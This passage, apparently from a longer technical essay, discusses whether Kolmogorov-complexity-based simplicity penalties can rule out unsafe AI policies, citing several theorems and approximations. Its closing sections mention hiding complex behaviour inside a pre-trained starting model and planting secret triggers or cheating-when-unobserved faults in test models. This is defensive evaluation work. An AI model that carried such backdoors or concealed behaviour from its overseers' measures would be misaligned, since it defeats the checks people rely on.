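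The proof shows that a short program can describe any such network by listing where its non-zero weights are, and that a network can store any program as a pattern of non-zero weights, with a small circuit to read it. Since changing the reference machine adds only a constant to K(f), the theorem holds on every machine.

This result holds only in the limit, though. For a program of about a million bits, the formula gives 52,000 weights, but the matrix in Musat's proof would need about 390,000. For rules of a few hundred bits, the theorem provides no useful estimate.

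The theorem also concerns the smallest weights that could perform the task, and Musat doesn't claim that training finds them. He shows that if the weights of ever-larger looped networks are drawn independently from a common distribution, either small total weights become vanishingly unlikely or almost none of the networks ever produce any output. Mingard and colleagues found a bias toward simple functions in randomly weighted networks, but those networks had a fixed size and no loop. Evidence from one architecture may therefore not apply to another.

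### A safe approximation for known kinds of data

Another way to get a computable estimate of complexity is to restrict where the data come from. Bloem, Mota and colleagues (2014), in *A Safe Approximation for Kolmogorov Complexity*, assume that the source belongs to a known class of models and use that class to construct an estimate of K. The probability that this estimate is off by more than k bits falls exponentially with k.

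The simplest case is a single known source that produces each string x with a computable probability p(x). The estimate of K(x) is then −log2 p(x), which is more than k bits too high only when p(x) is less than 2^(−k) × 2^(−K(x)). By Kraft's inequality, the strings that meet this condition have a combined probability below 2^(−k). The chance of overestimating by more than 20 bits is therefore less than one in a million on every prefix-free machine.

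The estimate can also be too low, but only by a constant that depends on the machine, because a program can always contain a description of p and a codeword for x. If the designers know only the source's class, they can average over that class, which multiplies the probability of a large error by a constant.

*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020), a review of the subject, notes that this analysis has not yet produced concrete classes of models for practical use. The review relies on the less formal assumption that natural data contain mainly the regularities a good compressor can find and no hidden mathematical constructions such as the digits of π.

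That assumption may be reasonable for photographs or DNA, but it is risky for an AI system's behaviour. A short program can expand a 100-bit seed into a million bits that look like coin tosses. A coin-toss model would put the complexity of that string at a million bits, though its true complexity might be a few hundred bits. Coin tosses would almost never produce such a string, but a programmer could generate one in seconds, and a training process could also produce one if doing so were rewarded.

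For the same reason, the approximation can't provide a lower limit on the complexity of every catastrophic policy, which the gap condition for budgets requires. Its guarantee covers nearly all random draws from a source, but a catastrophic policy may be one of the exceptions. Anyone who chooses a computable approximation also loses the assurance that different choices will eventually agree, as in Neth's dilemma.

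### Choosing and testing a penalty

Designers who use a simplicity penalty can avoid the worst problems by publishing the coding scheme before they collect the data. They should publish everything the decoder needs, including the software, the starting weights, the random seed and the settings of any prior. Otherwise, someone could hide complicated behaviour in a part that the penalty doesn't count. The most obvious hiding place is a large pre-trained model used as a starting point, because a slightly fine-tuned version of it will have a short description whatever the original model does.

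Designers can then report the penalty under several different kinds of code, such as quantised size, requential length and KL divergence from a prior. If one model is simpler than another under all of them, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the quirks of one code. If the rankings differ, as they do for large and small networks, the designers need a reason to trust one code for the decision they are making.

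Neither step shows that simple models are safe. A fraud detector trained on forgeries that all use the same typeface can get a perfect score by checking the typeface, and that rule is far simpler than recognising fraud. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that people should be suspicious when a hard problem seems to have a simple solution, since the solution probably relies on superficial features that will fail elsewhere. It uses a small network to look for these shortcuts. If that network can solve a supposedly difficult task, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

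Designers can test directly whether a penalty separates safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour. They could train several hundred models with known faults, such as secret triggers or a habit of cheating when nobody is checking, and compare their description lengths with those of sound models. If none of 300 faulty models falls under the length limit, the designers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of faulty models produced in the same way would. The test would give little evidence about faults that nobody thought to plant.

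Such a test can also be too favourable because training often misses short solutions. A faulty model that takes 2.8 million bits to describe after ordinary training might have an 870-bit equivalent that the optimiser never found. Designers should therefore also measure some short unsafe solutions written by hand, as Shaw and colleagues did with parity. If an unsafe solution has a shorter description than the intended one and fits the training data equally well, the penalty favours it, and a better optimiser will be more likely to find it.
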